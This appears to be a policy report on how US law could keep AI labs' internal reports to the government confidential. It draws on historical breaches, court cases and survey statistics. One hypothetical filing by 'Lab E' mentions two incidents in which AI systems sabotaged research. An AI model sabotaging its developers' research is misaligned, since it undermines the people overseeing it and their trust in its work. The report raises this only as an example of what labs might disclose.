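CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious candidate to collect the reports, and it could probably make the CIPSEA pledge. The law's confidentiality rules apply to data that "an agency" acquires for exclusively statistical purposes, even if that agency doesn't specialise in statistics. *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA)*, an attachment to the paperwork for a government survey, reproduces the law's definition of an agency, which includes any executive agency, and CAISI is part of one.

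CAISI could not, however, appoint outside experts as agents, because only a recognised statistical agency or unit may do that. To be recognised, a body must do mainly statistical work, and the White House budget office must designate it. CAISI mainly tests individual models and reaches agreements with the companies that develop them. The U.S. Code's *Statistical agencies* also requires a recognised body to produce timely statistics credibly and objectively. Because CAISI negotiates with labs over the safety of their next models, it would struggle to persuade them that it wanted their data only for statistics.

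A separate statistical office inside CAISSI might qualify. One precedent is the Agriculture Department's National Animal Health Monitoring System, a recognised statistical unit within an agency that also regulates animal health. The CAISSI office would need its own staff, files and computer systems, and its director would need to be able to refuse requests from the rest of CAISSI. It might have fewer than ten employees, since it would survey only a handful of labs.

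Alternatively, the Census Bureau could collect the reports and swear in a few of CAISSI's specialists to help interpret them, which the law allows. But a specialist who learned Lab E's figure would not be allowed to let it influence a later decision about which lab's model to test first. The specialist would still remember the figure, and a lab that CAISSI then chose for testing would suspect a breach whether or not one had occurred. It would be better for the specialists to have no part in supervising labs while the figures remained sensitive.

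### Four people ask for Lab E's report

Lab E's report lists the acceleration of 3, the share of the lab's total compute used for internal inference, and two serious incidents in which AI systems sabotaged research. People learn that the report exists, and four of them want a copy.

**A journalist** files a FOIA request. If only ordinary business secrecy protects the report, the agency normally notifies Lab E, which objects. The agency withholds the confidential parts under Exemption 4 and releases the rest, perhaps the form's questions and the date of filing. The journalist can sue, and a judge will ask whether Lab E kept the figures private, whether the government promised secrecy and what harm release would do. If the agency instead decides to release the confidential parts, Lab E can sue to stop it. Under section 705(d), the journalist would lose unless the President chose to disclose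 the report. The two volunteered-information laws would protect only the technical details of an attack or weakness, if the incidents involved one. Under CIPSEA and Title 13, the request would fail whether or not release would cause competitive harm.

**A rival** is suing Lab E for stealing trade secrets and wants the report as evidence that Lab E's research sped up just after an engineer changed jobs. The rival subpoenas the agency and asks Lab E for its copy. FOIA exemptions do not stop a court from ordering either of them to hand it over. A judge would weigh how relevant the report is and could let the rival's outside lawyers read it but forbid them to show it to the rival's staff. That would give Lab E some protection, but it would have to trust the opposing lawyers to keep its most sensitive figures from their own client.

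Section 705(d) does not mention courts, so Lab E and the rival would have to argue over whether giving the report to a judge counts as disclosing it. CIPSEA would keep the agency from handing over its copy but would not protect the copy in Lab E's files. Title 13 protects both copies, because Congress changed the law after the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that another agency could demand companies' own copies of their census reports. Even under Title 13, the rival could ask for the computer logs from which Lab E calculated its figures, because copying a number from an ordinary business record into a government form does not make the record secret.

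**An antitrust prosecutor** at the Justice Department suspects that several labs secretly agreed to slow down, as users allege in September's proposed class action. Lab E's figures would show whether it slowed down. If the report had only ordinary business secrecy protection, the agency could usually share it with the prosecutor, since the Trade Secrets Act does not generally stop officials from passing information to colleagues who need it for lawful work.

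Section 705(d) is harder to interpret. Until 1992 it had a second paragraph that barred disclosure of price-control data from the early 1950s "to another Federal agency" but made exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Lab E could argue that Congress repealed those exceptions, so only the President can now release anything to anyone outside the agency. The prosecutor could reply that Congress mentioned other agencies when it wanted to keep information from them, and that the surviving paragraph doesn't mention them. Both readings are reasonable, so section 705(d) may not keep a lab's report from prosecutors.

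The 2002 infrastructure law would block the use of protected information in a civil antitrust case without Lab E's consent. But it allows officials to use that information to investigate crimes, which can include price-fixing and similar agreements. The 2015 law's short list of crimes does not include antitrust offences. CIPSEA and Title 13 would bar the prosecutor from using the report at all, even to start a case, because law enforcement is a nonstatistical purpose. The prosecutor could still demand Lab E's emails and logs directly from the company.

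**A congressional committee** might ask which lab has tripled its speed. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and courts have been reluctant to help companies resist such disclosures. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an oil company tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee its confidential estimates of natural gas reserves. The company lost, partly because the courts presumed that the subcommittee would handle the data responsibly. The 2002 infrastructure law expressly allows disclosure to committees with jurisdiction. Section 705(d) no longer mentions Congress.

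CIPSEA and Title 13 contain no exception for Congress, so the committee would probably be refused. It could then subpoena Lab E. If the committee obtained the figure by any route, a member could read it aloud at a hearing without facing the criminal penalties in these laws, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say as part of their legislative work. A lab that files under any law weaker than these statistical ones is relying on politicians, as well as officials, to choose to keep its figure secret.

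### What a new statute would have to add

The existing laws force a choice between strong secrecy and the power to act on a report. Under section 705 the government can compel a report and act on it, but the secrecy depends on the President, the fine is small and the authority may expire next week. Under CIPSEA or Title 13 the secrecy is strong, but the government could not act on a report from Lab E even if it showed a threefold acceleration. A statute written for AI reporting could combine the penalties in CIPSEA and Title 13 with a limited right to act on the reports.

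The most important clause would list what officials may do with a report. It might allow them to question the lab, inspect the supporting records, test its models and warn senior officials. If Congress also wanted officials to have the power to delay a model, it would have to include that power explicitly. The clause would forbid all other uses, including in antitrust cases, tax audits and decisions about government contracts. Some legislators would object to barring prosecutors from evidence of a crime. The bar could cover only the report, so that prosecutors could still obtain the underlying records, as they can under the Census law now.

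Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan for quarterly filings relies on FOIA exemptions for secrecy. Those exemptions would keep the reports from most journalists, but not from another agency, a congressional committee or someone with a subpoena. At a minimum, Congress should exempt the reports from FOIA by name, so that their secrecy does not depend on a judge finding that a lab customarily keeps a figure private. Like any such law passed since October 2009, the new one would have to specifically cite FOIA's exemption for information that other statutes keep secret, a requirement drafters can easily miss.

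The statute would need separate clauses for courts and Congress. For courts, it could copy Title 13's protection for the copy of a report that a company keeps, while making clear that the logs and emails behind the report remain ordinary evidence. For Congress, it could follow tax law, which lets the chairs of the tax-writing committees obtain an individual company's return but normally requires the committees to examine it in closed session. A similar rule would let a few members learn that Lab E's research had tripled in speed without giving the figure to every congressional office. The rule could not stop a determined member from leaking the figure, but fewer people would be able to leak it.

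CIPSEA's five-year maximum prison term is a better starting point for punishing leaks by officials and contractors than the Defense Production Act's one-year maximum. Even the $100,000 fine in H.R. 7688 would be small compared with what a trader or a rival might pay for the date of a lab's next big training run, so prison has to be the main deterrent. The duty of secrecy should also continue after people leave government, since many people qualified to read the reports will have worked at labs or will want to.

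Finally, the protections for the reports should last longer than the government's power to collect them. Congress may want reporting to expire after some years, because today's measures of research automation will become obsolete. It could follow the 2015 cybersecurity law, under which collection ends on a fixed date but information companies have already shared stays protected. The statute should also state from the start any circumstances in which the government may publish a lab's figures. Under *Monsanto*, if Congress promises confidentiality without exceptions and later breaks that promise, taxpayers could have to compensate the labs.

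A separate law would be better than an emergency exception to CIPSEA, even though Congress could write the exception in a few lines. CIPSEA's confidentiality pledge also covers surveys of farms, hospitals and thousands of ordinary businesses, all of which would have reason to fear further exceptions. A separate law would confine the risk to the few companies it covered, and they would know before filing their first report that someone might act on it.

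## How have government promises of confidentiality failed?

In most known cases, officials opened confidential reports deliberately and with some claim to legal authority. Congress changed the law, or prosecutors found that the law protected less than the reporting form had promised. Insiders and hackers have also exposed secrets, though hackers have mostly attacked regulators rather than statistical agencies. Heavier penalties for leaks are the easiest safeguard for Congress to add, but they would have prevented few of these failures.

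### A wartime Congress opens the files

From 1929 the census law protected the answers of both businesses and individuals. In March 1942 Congress set that protection aside in the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give any record "now or hereafter in the possession" of the department to any agency that wanted it for the war. Because of the word "now", companies lost protection even for answers they had already filed. The Census Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had suggested the change. His predecessor had fought a similar plan, and the Roosevelt administration had forced him to retire.

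Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, found archival records of at least 31 requests in the first 96 days after the president issued the rules for sharing, 26 of them from the War Production Board. Of the nine episodes they could document in detail, five involved lists of company names and addresses, and four involved production figures for individual plants. Only the Tennessee Valley Authority did not get the data it wanted, partly because a trade association had collected much of it. Businesses seem to have accepted most of this sharing as part of planning for the war.

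The 1942 act also made it legal for the Census Bureau to disclose information about individuals. In August 1943 the Secret Service, which was investigating threats against President Roosevelt, asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The bureau released information on 79 people, HeraldNet reports. Because this took only seven days, two researchers suspected that such requests were routine, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, though they found no record of names released from other areas. The bureau had also supplied aggregate data that helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It apologised for that in 2000, but the researchers did not show that it had shared names as well until 2007, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released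 Japanese Americans' individual data*.

The stricter rules returned when the wartime provision lapsed in 1947, but by then other agencies had the data. A later Congress can repeal any statute, so a report is completely protected only if the government no longer has it. In the 1920s, a congressional committee threatened to subpoena individual carmakers' figures from Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who is said to have replied that he would burn them first.

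A deletion schedule would be more orderly. The agency could keep each lab's acceleration figure, which it needs to compare years, and delete the compute breakdowns and incident descriptions after a year or two. Congress could also say that any loosening of the confidentiality rules applies only to information filed afterward. A future Congress could override that, but it would have to do so openly, and under *Monsanto* the government might owe the labs compensation.

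### When the law protects less than the form promised

In the 1950s the Census Bureau told companies on its form that only sworn census employees would see their reports, and that nobody could use them for "taxation, investigation or regulation". The bureau also sent each company a spare copy of the form, marked for the company's own files. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company, demanded the company's copies. St. Regis refused, risking a penalty of $100 a day.

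In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the company had to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) its own copies of its census reports. The census law restricted the officials who received the reports but did not mention copies kept by the company. Neither the confidentiality wording on the census form nor a presidential proclamation could extend the statute. Within the government, the Commerce Department wanted the copies protected, while the FTC wanted to read them. The Solicitor General, who argued the government's case, had concluded that the law did protect them.

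The FTC could have used its own powers to ask companies the same questions, and Ed Goldfield, a census official, later recalled telling its staff to do so. They answered that a company would have filled in the census form honestly because it believed the form was confidential, and that answers to the FTC would be less credible. The promise of secrecy had made the form more useful as evidence, and a lab's candid estimate of how much AI is speeding up its research would attract prosecutors and litigants for the same reason.

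Ten months after the ruling, Congress passed *Public Law 87-813* (1962), which barred other agencies from requiring companies' own copies of their census reports. The amended law also made those copies immune from legal process. This fixed the problem only for census reports. A law on AI reporting should give the same protection to a lab's copies of its reports, its drafts, and its correspondence with the agency about them. A lab that files every quarter needs its old reports to calculate the next one consistently, so it could not easily destroy its copies, as Chief Justice Warren had remarked to a colleague that a company could.

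### When one agency wants another's files

Oil companies lost their confidentiality protection through an exception that Congress had written to save them paperwork. The Federal Reports Act of December 1942 let an agency pass confidential data to a second agency if the second could compel the same data itself under threat of criminal penalties. Officials at the budget office thought the exception was for two statistical agencies sharing one questionnaire. The Justice Department thought it qualified too, because it could use grand jury subpoenas.

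In the 1950s, oil companies voluntarily gave production figures to the Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department. Companies could tick a box on the form to keep their figures confidential from everyone except defence agencies. In early 1957 petrol prices jumped during the Suez crisis, and Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for all of Interior's oil files for an antitrust investigation. Interior refused to share the confidential ones. Brownell asked again that summer, and in September Interior handed them over despite the bureau director's objections. The Justice Department obtained indictments of 29 oil companies in 1958, but the judge acquitted them in February 1960 after hearing only the prosecution's side. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the bureau's figures had played a part in the trial, so breaking the promise may not have helped the government's case.

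The dispute came back in 1990. By then the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical arm, collected the oil figures. Justice Lewis Powell had already warned, dissenting when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), that antitrust enforcers could get from the department what legal safeguards might bar them from getting directly. EIA's published policy allowed other departments to have identifiable data only for statistics, with a few exceptions. The Justice Department asked for figures on named companies while investigating heating oil prices, and later the rise in petrol prices after Iraq invaded Kuwait. EIA refused to provide company figures and offered aggregates instead.

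The two sides took the question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In March 1991 it ruled that a 1974 energy law required EIA to hand over the figures, according to the National Research Council's *Private Lives and Public Policies* (1993). EIA then had to write to about 25,000 respondents that its policy had changed, including for figures they had already filed. Justice closed both investigations after receiving only aggregates, but it maintained that it was entitled to the company-level data and would ask again if it needed to. CIPSEA, the 2002 law on statistical secrecy, later gave EIA a better legal basis for promising confidentiality. By 2018 EIA was using the CIPSEA pledge for 11 surveys, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019).

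EIA's respondents had relied on an agency policy, but a statute overrode it. Labs could repeat the mistake by relying on the Trade Secrets Act. The Act probably does not stop agencies from sharing companies' secrets with each other, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999).

The new statute should therefore name the offices that may see a lab's report, instead of describing them by their powers, and should expressly override other laws on information sharing. If an agency not named in the statute claims access anyway, a judge should decide, and the report should stay where it is until then. Interior had no such backing in 1957, when the Attorney General was one of the most powerful people in the administration.

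### When officials skip the conditions

Tax records have some of the strongest protection in federal law. After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies unless those agencies met strict conditions. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, as far as the law allowed. The next month the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a way for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to obtain taxpayers' addresses, and several IRS officials resigned.

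Some of this sharing was legal. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the IRS may disclose an address for a criminal investigation if the request is valid, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D. C. Circuit Review*. But a valid request must include the taxpayer's address, and the IRS had not confirmed that ICE's did. Two days after that ruling, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found in a separate case that the IRS had broken the tax code "approximately 42,695 times", The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing* reports.

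Judge Kollar-Kotelly halted the IRS's sharing of taxpayer information with ICE in November 2025, and another federal court, in Massachusetts, issued its own injunction. Bramwell's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* reports that the D.C. Circuit later upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order unanimously. According to Public Citizen's *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*, the appeals court found the procedure in "direct violation" of the legal requirements.

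The courts did enforce the law, which should reassure a lab somewhat, but only after ICE had tens of thousands of addresses. A court could likewise forbid further use of a lab's compute figures, but officials who had seen the figures would still know them.

A waiting period would give a court time to act before a report is released. If an agency outside the statute's list asked for Lab E's report, the agency holding it would notify the lab, as agencies already do for FOIA requests, and wait, say, ten working days before releasing anything. If notice would compromise a criminal investigation, a judge could approve the request instead. The wait need not delay early warning, because officials on the list would already have the report. Each request should also cover only one lab and state its purpose, because agencies that exchange records in bulk can easily skip checking each one.

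### Insiders and politicians

The best-known leak from a statistical office exposed an aggregate, the Agriculture Department's estimates of the cotton crop. In 1905 these estimates could move the price of cotton as soon as they came out, and everyone was supposed to receive them at the same moment. Edwin Holmes, a statistician in the department, passed the figures to speculators in advance. He is said to have signalled to them by adjusting a window blind, though that story may have been embellished.

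The department dismissed Holmes and created a board to prepare the estimates. Its members eventually worked behind locked doors, with no outside contact until the estimates were released. In 1909 Congress made it a crime for officials to leak crop information early or to speculate on it. No farmer's own report had leaked, so rules that protected only respondents would not have helped.

An industry-wide figure for research acceleration could move markets, since investors can buy shares in Google's owner, Alphabet, and in the companies that supply AI chips. The government should release such a figure to everyone at once, let very few people see it beforehand, and forbid those people to trade in AI companies. These rules would have to apply to the most senior officials too. On 1 June 2018, President Trump had already seen that morning's jobs figures when he tweeted, about an hour before their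 release, that he was looking forward to them. Traders took this as a hint that the figures were good, and bond yields rose.

The 2011 oil-trading leak did involve company-level data. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects large traders' positions, and the law forbids it to publish anything that would reveal a named trader's holdings. In August 2011 the office of Senator Bernie Sanders gave the press a confidential list of who held positions in oil in the summer of 2008, when the price passed $140 a barrel. Sanders argued that the public deserved to know how far speculators had driven up the price. The positions were three years old and so of little use to rivals for trading, but firms feared that the list would reveal their strategies.

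Sanders had a real public-interest argument for disclosure, and a senator who learned that one lab had tripled its research speed would have a stronger one. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution's protection for legislators' speech did not cover arranging for a private publisher to print secret papers. But confidentiality laws often punish only the agency's own staff, and prosecutors are reluctant to charge a senator for informing the public. Congress left the commission's secrecy rule largely unchanged.

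The practical safeguard is to give politicians less to leak. A committee that wants to know whether any lab has passed a threshold could get only a yes or no. If members need the report itself, they could read it in a secure room and leave without a copy.

### Break-ins

Companies file their public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through its computer system, EDGAR. They can submit test filings first, and some include real, unpublished results in them. In 2016 hackers used a flaw in the part of EDGAR that handled test filings to steal thousands of files. Traders working with them bought and sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made more than $4 million. SEC staff found and repaired the flaw that year, but the agency didn't learn until August 2017 that thieves might have traded on the stolen files.

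The SEC did not need real figures in practice filings. After the break-in, it looked for other data it could do without, and in 2019 it changed a planned rule that would have required investment funds to file confidential portfolio reports every month. Funds still had to compile the figures monthly, but they filed them after the end of the quarter unless the SEC asked for them sooner. In 2024 the SEC voted to require monthly filing after all because it wanted more recent information, and then postponed the change.

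Labs' reports involve the same trade-off between freshness and exposure. A lab could promptly file a few ratios and keep the detailed compute logs on its own premises, where examiners could inspect them. A thief who broke into the government's system would then get only the ratios, and the government would lose little early warning as long as the ratios arrived on time.

The government kept files in its chemical security tool for too long. Sites with dangerous chemicals had used the tool to send the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists of what they stored and plans for protecting it. Congress let the legal authority for the programme behind the tool lapse in July 2023, so CISA could no longer enforce it, but the agency was still storing the security plans six months later. In January 2024 an intruder got into the tool through a flaw in a remote-access product and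 came back several times over two days. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruder had taken anything, but in June it warned companies that someone might have seen their submissions.

Any reporting law is likely to have an expiry date, so it should say what happens to labs' filings if the power to collect them lapses. The law could require the agency to delete company-level data within 90 days of the lapse unless Congress renews that power.

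In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had been reading the email of about a hundred officials since mid-2023. The messages included highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY cut back on the information they sent the regulator electronically. A secure filing system would not have prevented the exposure, because examiners discuss what they read by email.

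An office that supervises only five labs can be strict about this. Five quarterly reports, with all the notes on them, would fit on one computer with no internet connection. The office could require staff to do all their work on the reports on that computer and to keep the labs' figures out of email.

### How much comfort is there in the record?

Statistical agencies come out of these cases better than regulators do:

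| Case | Did a statistical agency hold the data? | Did others get company-level data? | Was it clearly illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton report, 1905 | Yes | No, an aggregate | Disputed in court |
| Census files, 1942–47 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bureau of Mines, 1957–58 | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| St. Regis, 1961 | No, the company did | Yes | No |
| EIA, 1990–91 | Yes | No | No |
| Oil positions, 2011 | No | Yes | Unclear |
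| EDGAR, 2016 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical security tool, 2024 | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Bank regulator's email, 2023–25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tax records, 2025 | No | No, individuals' addresses | Yes |

None of these cases involved a statistical agency's employee clearly breaking the law by selling or leaking a company's report. Such agencies have collected reports from a great many companies for more than a century, so the lack of a well-known case is some evidence that their staff keep secrets well.

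The small number of known breaches is weaker evidence of kept promises than it seems, because officials have forgotten or hidden earlier disclosures. In 1975 Joseph Duncan, a senior statistical policy official, told fellow statisticians that he did not know of one breach of a confidentiality pledge by federal statisticians. Yet in 1958 his own office had failed to keep the oil companies' files from the Justice Department. Peyton Stapp, who handled that dispute, wrote at the time that he knew of no earlier case of such confidential data going to law enforcers, and added, "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". Stapp seems not to have known about the wartime sharing, which had ended in 1947. Anderson and Seltzer found no complete register of the wartime requests and had to piece the story together from scattered letters. If requests had continued at the rate of the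 first 96 days, there would have been about 600.

An employee who reads a figure to a friend over the phone may leave no record, whereas official sharing produces letters. But a company that suspects a rival has seen its figures has good reason to complain, so a long history of such leaks would probably have led to a scandal or a lawsuit.

The record also comes mostly from reports that few people would pay to see. A filing that gives the date of a leading lab's next training run would be worth far more to a foreign spy than a canning company's census return, and there would be only a handful of such filings to steal. The low rate of known leaks per form is therefore weak evidence about the risk to each of these filings.

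Labs would have better evidence of whether their reports stay confidential if the agency published a yearly count of outside requests for them, broken down by who asked, on what legal basis and whether they succeeded. If the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Mines had done this, companies would have learned of the sharing within about a year instead of decades later. Rivals would learn nothing about anyone's research from the count.

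## Do companies answer government surveys, and are the answers useful?

Most large companies answer government surveys when the law requires it, though some go to court first. Official results usually come out too late to serve as a warning. The closest precedent for collecting labs' internal figures is the Line of Business programme of the 1970s, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made large manufacturers report their profits product by product. The companies lost in court but delayed the programme for years, and the FTC dropped it soon after it began to produce results.

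### The Line of Business programme

During the 1960s many American companies merged into conglomerates, which reported a single profit figure for all their unrelated businesses. Outsiders could no longer tell whether one business, such as breakfast cereal, was unusually profitable, which can be a sign of weak competition. In 1970 the FTC began designing a form to collect profits for each line of business, and it tested the form on a limited group of companies using 1973 figures. In August 1975 it ordered about 450 of the largest manufacturers to report their figures for 1974.

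Each company had to report revenue, costs, profits and assets for every line of business, using the FTC's categories instead of its own. The form had about 260 categories, and the companies together had more than 4,000 lines of business, according to a history of the FTC's economists from the American Antitrust Institute (2018). A rival that saw a company's form would have learned which of that company's products made money, and so which markets were worth entering.

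Of the 450 companies, 180 asked the FTC to withdraw its orders. The FTC refused, and the dispute went to court. The companies argued that the FTC had skipped the formal procedure for making rules, that filing would cost too much, and that rivals could work out individual figures from the published totals. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them on every point in *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978). Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding law let it demand reports from companies, and the court repeated an earlier ruling that "official curiosity" was a good enough reason.

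The judges did not decide whether the totals would be safe to publish, calling that objection premature because the FTC had published nothing yet. The FTC had promised in its regulations to use the data only for statistical reports and to keep companies unidentifiable. A company could also attach a note explaining why its figures would be easy to pick out. The court held that even a valid worry about publication did not excuse a company from filing.

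Nine companies that the FTC was already pursuing in antitrust cases feared that its lawyers would look up their answers. The court told them to raise the matter in those cases. They had some reason to worry. Only the FTC's own regulation restricted how it used the reports, and one stated aim of the programme was to choose industries to investigate, which comes close to choosing companies when an industry has only three large ones. In 1980 the U.S. Congress wrote the protection into law, so that only sworn FTC staff could examine a company's report, and only for statistics.

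The cost of filing was a weaker objection. The FTC estimated an average of 960 hours and $24,000 per company each year. Five companies gave the trial court figures between $150,000 and $3 million, but the judge thought they had assumed more precise accounting than the form required, since it accepted informed estimates. F. M. Scherer, a former head of the FTC's economics bureau, later said business friends had told him privately that filing was not very costly. He thought companies really feared that the FTC would use the data to sue them.

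An earlier survey supports Scherer. The FTC promised confidentiality and collected product-level sales for 1950 from the 1,000 largest manufacturers without much controversy. When it asked for similar figures for 1972, companies resisted. By then the FTC had begun bringing antitrust cases that relied on the structure of whole industries, and it had just published most of the 1950 data.

By April 1979 about 40% of the companies had still not filed for any year. About the same share had asked the FTC to withdraw its orders. The FTC had published no reports, and Congress's audit office, the GAO (1979), concluded that the programme had achieved none of its objectives, mainly because of the litigation. The auditors could not judge the quality of the data because the confidentiality rules kept them from seeing them.

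Companies claimed that the data wasn't useful because each of them divided shared expenses differently. A factory that makes two products, for example, has to decide how much of its rent and electricity to assign to each. The FTC replied that the differences would tend to cancel out in the totals and that its staff could correct for the rest. That argument is fair for 450 companies but poor for five labs that each decide how to divide a computing cluster between research and customers.

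The FTC eventually published five annual reports, and its listing for the *Annual Line of Business Report 1977* describes that one as the last. Outside economists, who could use the confidential data as FTC consultants, studied topics such as research spending, foreign trade and market concentration. The FTC's *1984 Annual Report* (1986) mentions numerous new research projects and many papers. A delay of several years mattered little for this research but would make a warning system useless.

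The FTC suspended collection in 1981, after President Reagan took office, and voted to end it in 1984. James Miller, the chairman at the time, later said that the programme had influential opponents in Congress, urged on by a lawyer for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' chief executives. He was trying to avoid unnecessary fights with Congress. Many economists had also stopped trusting accounting profits as evidence about competition. The FTC's less controversial survey of companies' overall finances survived by moving to the Census Bureau in 1983.

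### The official survey of research spending

The US government has surveyed companies about their research and development (R&D) since 1953. NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics centre, sponsors the survey with the Census Bureau. The survey for 2023 went to 46,000 of the roughly 1.16 million companies that have at least ten employees and work in the industries covered. The sample always includes the companies known to do the most R&D, so a leading American AI lab should get the form every year.

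The Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) states that companies are legally required to respond. Even so, only 71% did for 2023. The average for 2018 to 2022 was 69%, according to the Census Bureau's *2024-2026 Supporting Statement*. The missing responses matter less than these rates suggest, because large companies are more likely to respond. Among companies with a history of R&D, those that responded made up 94% of the group by size. If a large company leaves questions blank, analysts can often fill in the answers from its annual report or website.

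NCSES counts work as R&D if it is creative, follows a plan and is done either to learn something new or to find new uses for existing knowledge. Routine testing and quality control don't count unless they are an integral part of a research project. Companies still interpret the definition differently. For 2023, some stopped reporting spending that had never met the definition, which caused a "meaningful decrease" in the national total. NCSES did not revise the earlier years, so comparing 2022 with 2023 underestimates growth.

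The survey's accounting rules would cause a bigger problem for labs. R&D expense includes rent for equipment, but it includes the price of purchased equipment only gradually, as the equipment loses value. Suppose two labs each spend $2 billion a year on research staff. Lab A rents computing power for $10 billion a year. Lab B buys $10 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, or $2 billion a year. Compute is then 83% of Lab A's research spending and 50% of Lab B's, even if they run the same experiments on the same number of chips. A reporting form for labs would have to include the computing power they used, as well as what they paid.

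The results are also slow to appear. The 2024 survey went out on 26 March 2025, with answers due on 1 May, according to the Census Bureau's *Form BRD-1*. The headline result, that businesses had spent $765 billion on R&D in 2024, came out on 29 October 2026, according to NCSES's *Browse Library*. That was almost 22 months after 2024 ended. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 45-fold in 22 months. In half that time, Anthropic's models went from a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up on the company's training-code test.

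Most of the delay came after the deadline, though, and much of it is due to the survey's size. Staff run several hundred automated checks on tens of thousands of forms, ask companies about errors and estimate what is missing. Processing five forms should take them days or weeks.

### How a new question nearly doubled AI use

The Census Bureau also runs a much faster survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, with results every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a shop that used AI only to answer customers' emails could honestly say no. Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, writes that the share of businesses using AI by this measure rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

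The bureau then began asking about AI use "in any business function", and the rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. The new wording raised the rate more than businesses' adoption of AI had in the previous 20 months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the rate then staying between 17% and 20% until early May.

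Survey results also depend on how responses are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, so that a business with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as one with ten. Labs' figures would be just as sensitive to weighting. If four labs report an acceleration of 1.2 and Lab E reports 3, the simple average is about 1.6. If Lab E has half of the group's computing power, the average weighted by computing power is 2.1.

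A government will have to reword its questions as the labs' research changes. To keep the series usable, it could ask the old and new versions together for a quarter or two. This would take little extra work with so few respondents. A yes-or-no question like the Census Bureau's would be useless because every lab would answer yes.

One idea worth copying from the survey is to ask businesses what they expect to be doing in six months. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within that time, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. Labs could likewise forecast what share of research tasks AI will do by itself two quarters ahead, which would give officials back some of the time lost to reporting. But five labs could easily all be wrong in the same direction, whereas in a survey of many thousands of businesses, those that expect too much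 offset those that expect too little.

### Does it help to make answers compulsory?

Compulsory surveys get more answers, but they tend to be slower:

| Survey | Compulsory? | Response | Delay before results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of Business | Yes | About 60% of companies by April 1979 | More than four years for 1974 |
| Business R&D | Yes | 71% for 2023 | Almost 22 months for 2024 |
| Business Trends and Outlook | No | About 10% | Results every two weeks |
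| Job openings | No | About a third in 2025 | About five weeks |

The 10% figure comes from slides on the National Academies website and covers a period when about 117,000 businesses answered extra questions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' job openings survey got answers from well over half of its sample before the pandemic, but its response rate has since fallen. That drop shows the risk of relying on goodwill, because businesses can stop answering without ever deciding to refuse.

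These surveys differ in other ways, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the law. Canada's census provides a better test, though of households rather than companies. In 2011 Canada replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary one, and the response rate fell from 94% to 69%. It made the form compulsory again in 2016, and the rate rose to 98%.

Fines can't explain much of this. The census law sets a fine of up to $500 for a company that refuses to answer, and prosecutions are very rare. The Census Bureau mostly relies on reminders, phone calls and staff assigned to the largest companies. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which surveys multinational companies about their foreign operations, has stronger powers. It can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, before adjustment for inflation, but that is a small sum for a large AI company. Outside estimates of Anthropic's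 compute bill imply that it spends that much on computing about every 20 seconds. The bureau can also seek a court order to comply, and those responsible for a wilful refusal can face up to a year in prison.

A credible threat to compel answers can be enough to get companies to respond to a voluntary survey. In September 2021, during a worldwide shortage of computer chips, the Commerce Department asked chip makers and their customers for details of stocks, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would compel companies if they didn't cooperate. More than 150 responded, including nearly every major chip maker, though some held back information about individual customers. Commerce uses section 705 of the Defense Production Act to make defence suppliers answer surveys, but that section may lapse on 11 December. If it does and no new law replaces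 it, a similar threat to AI labs would be much less convincing.

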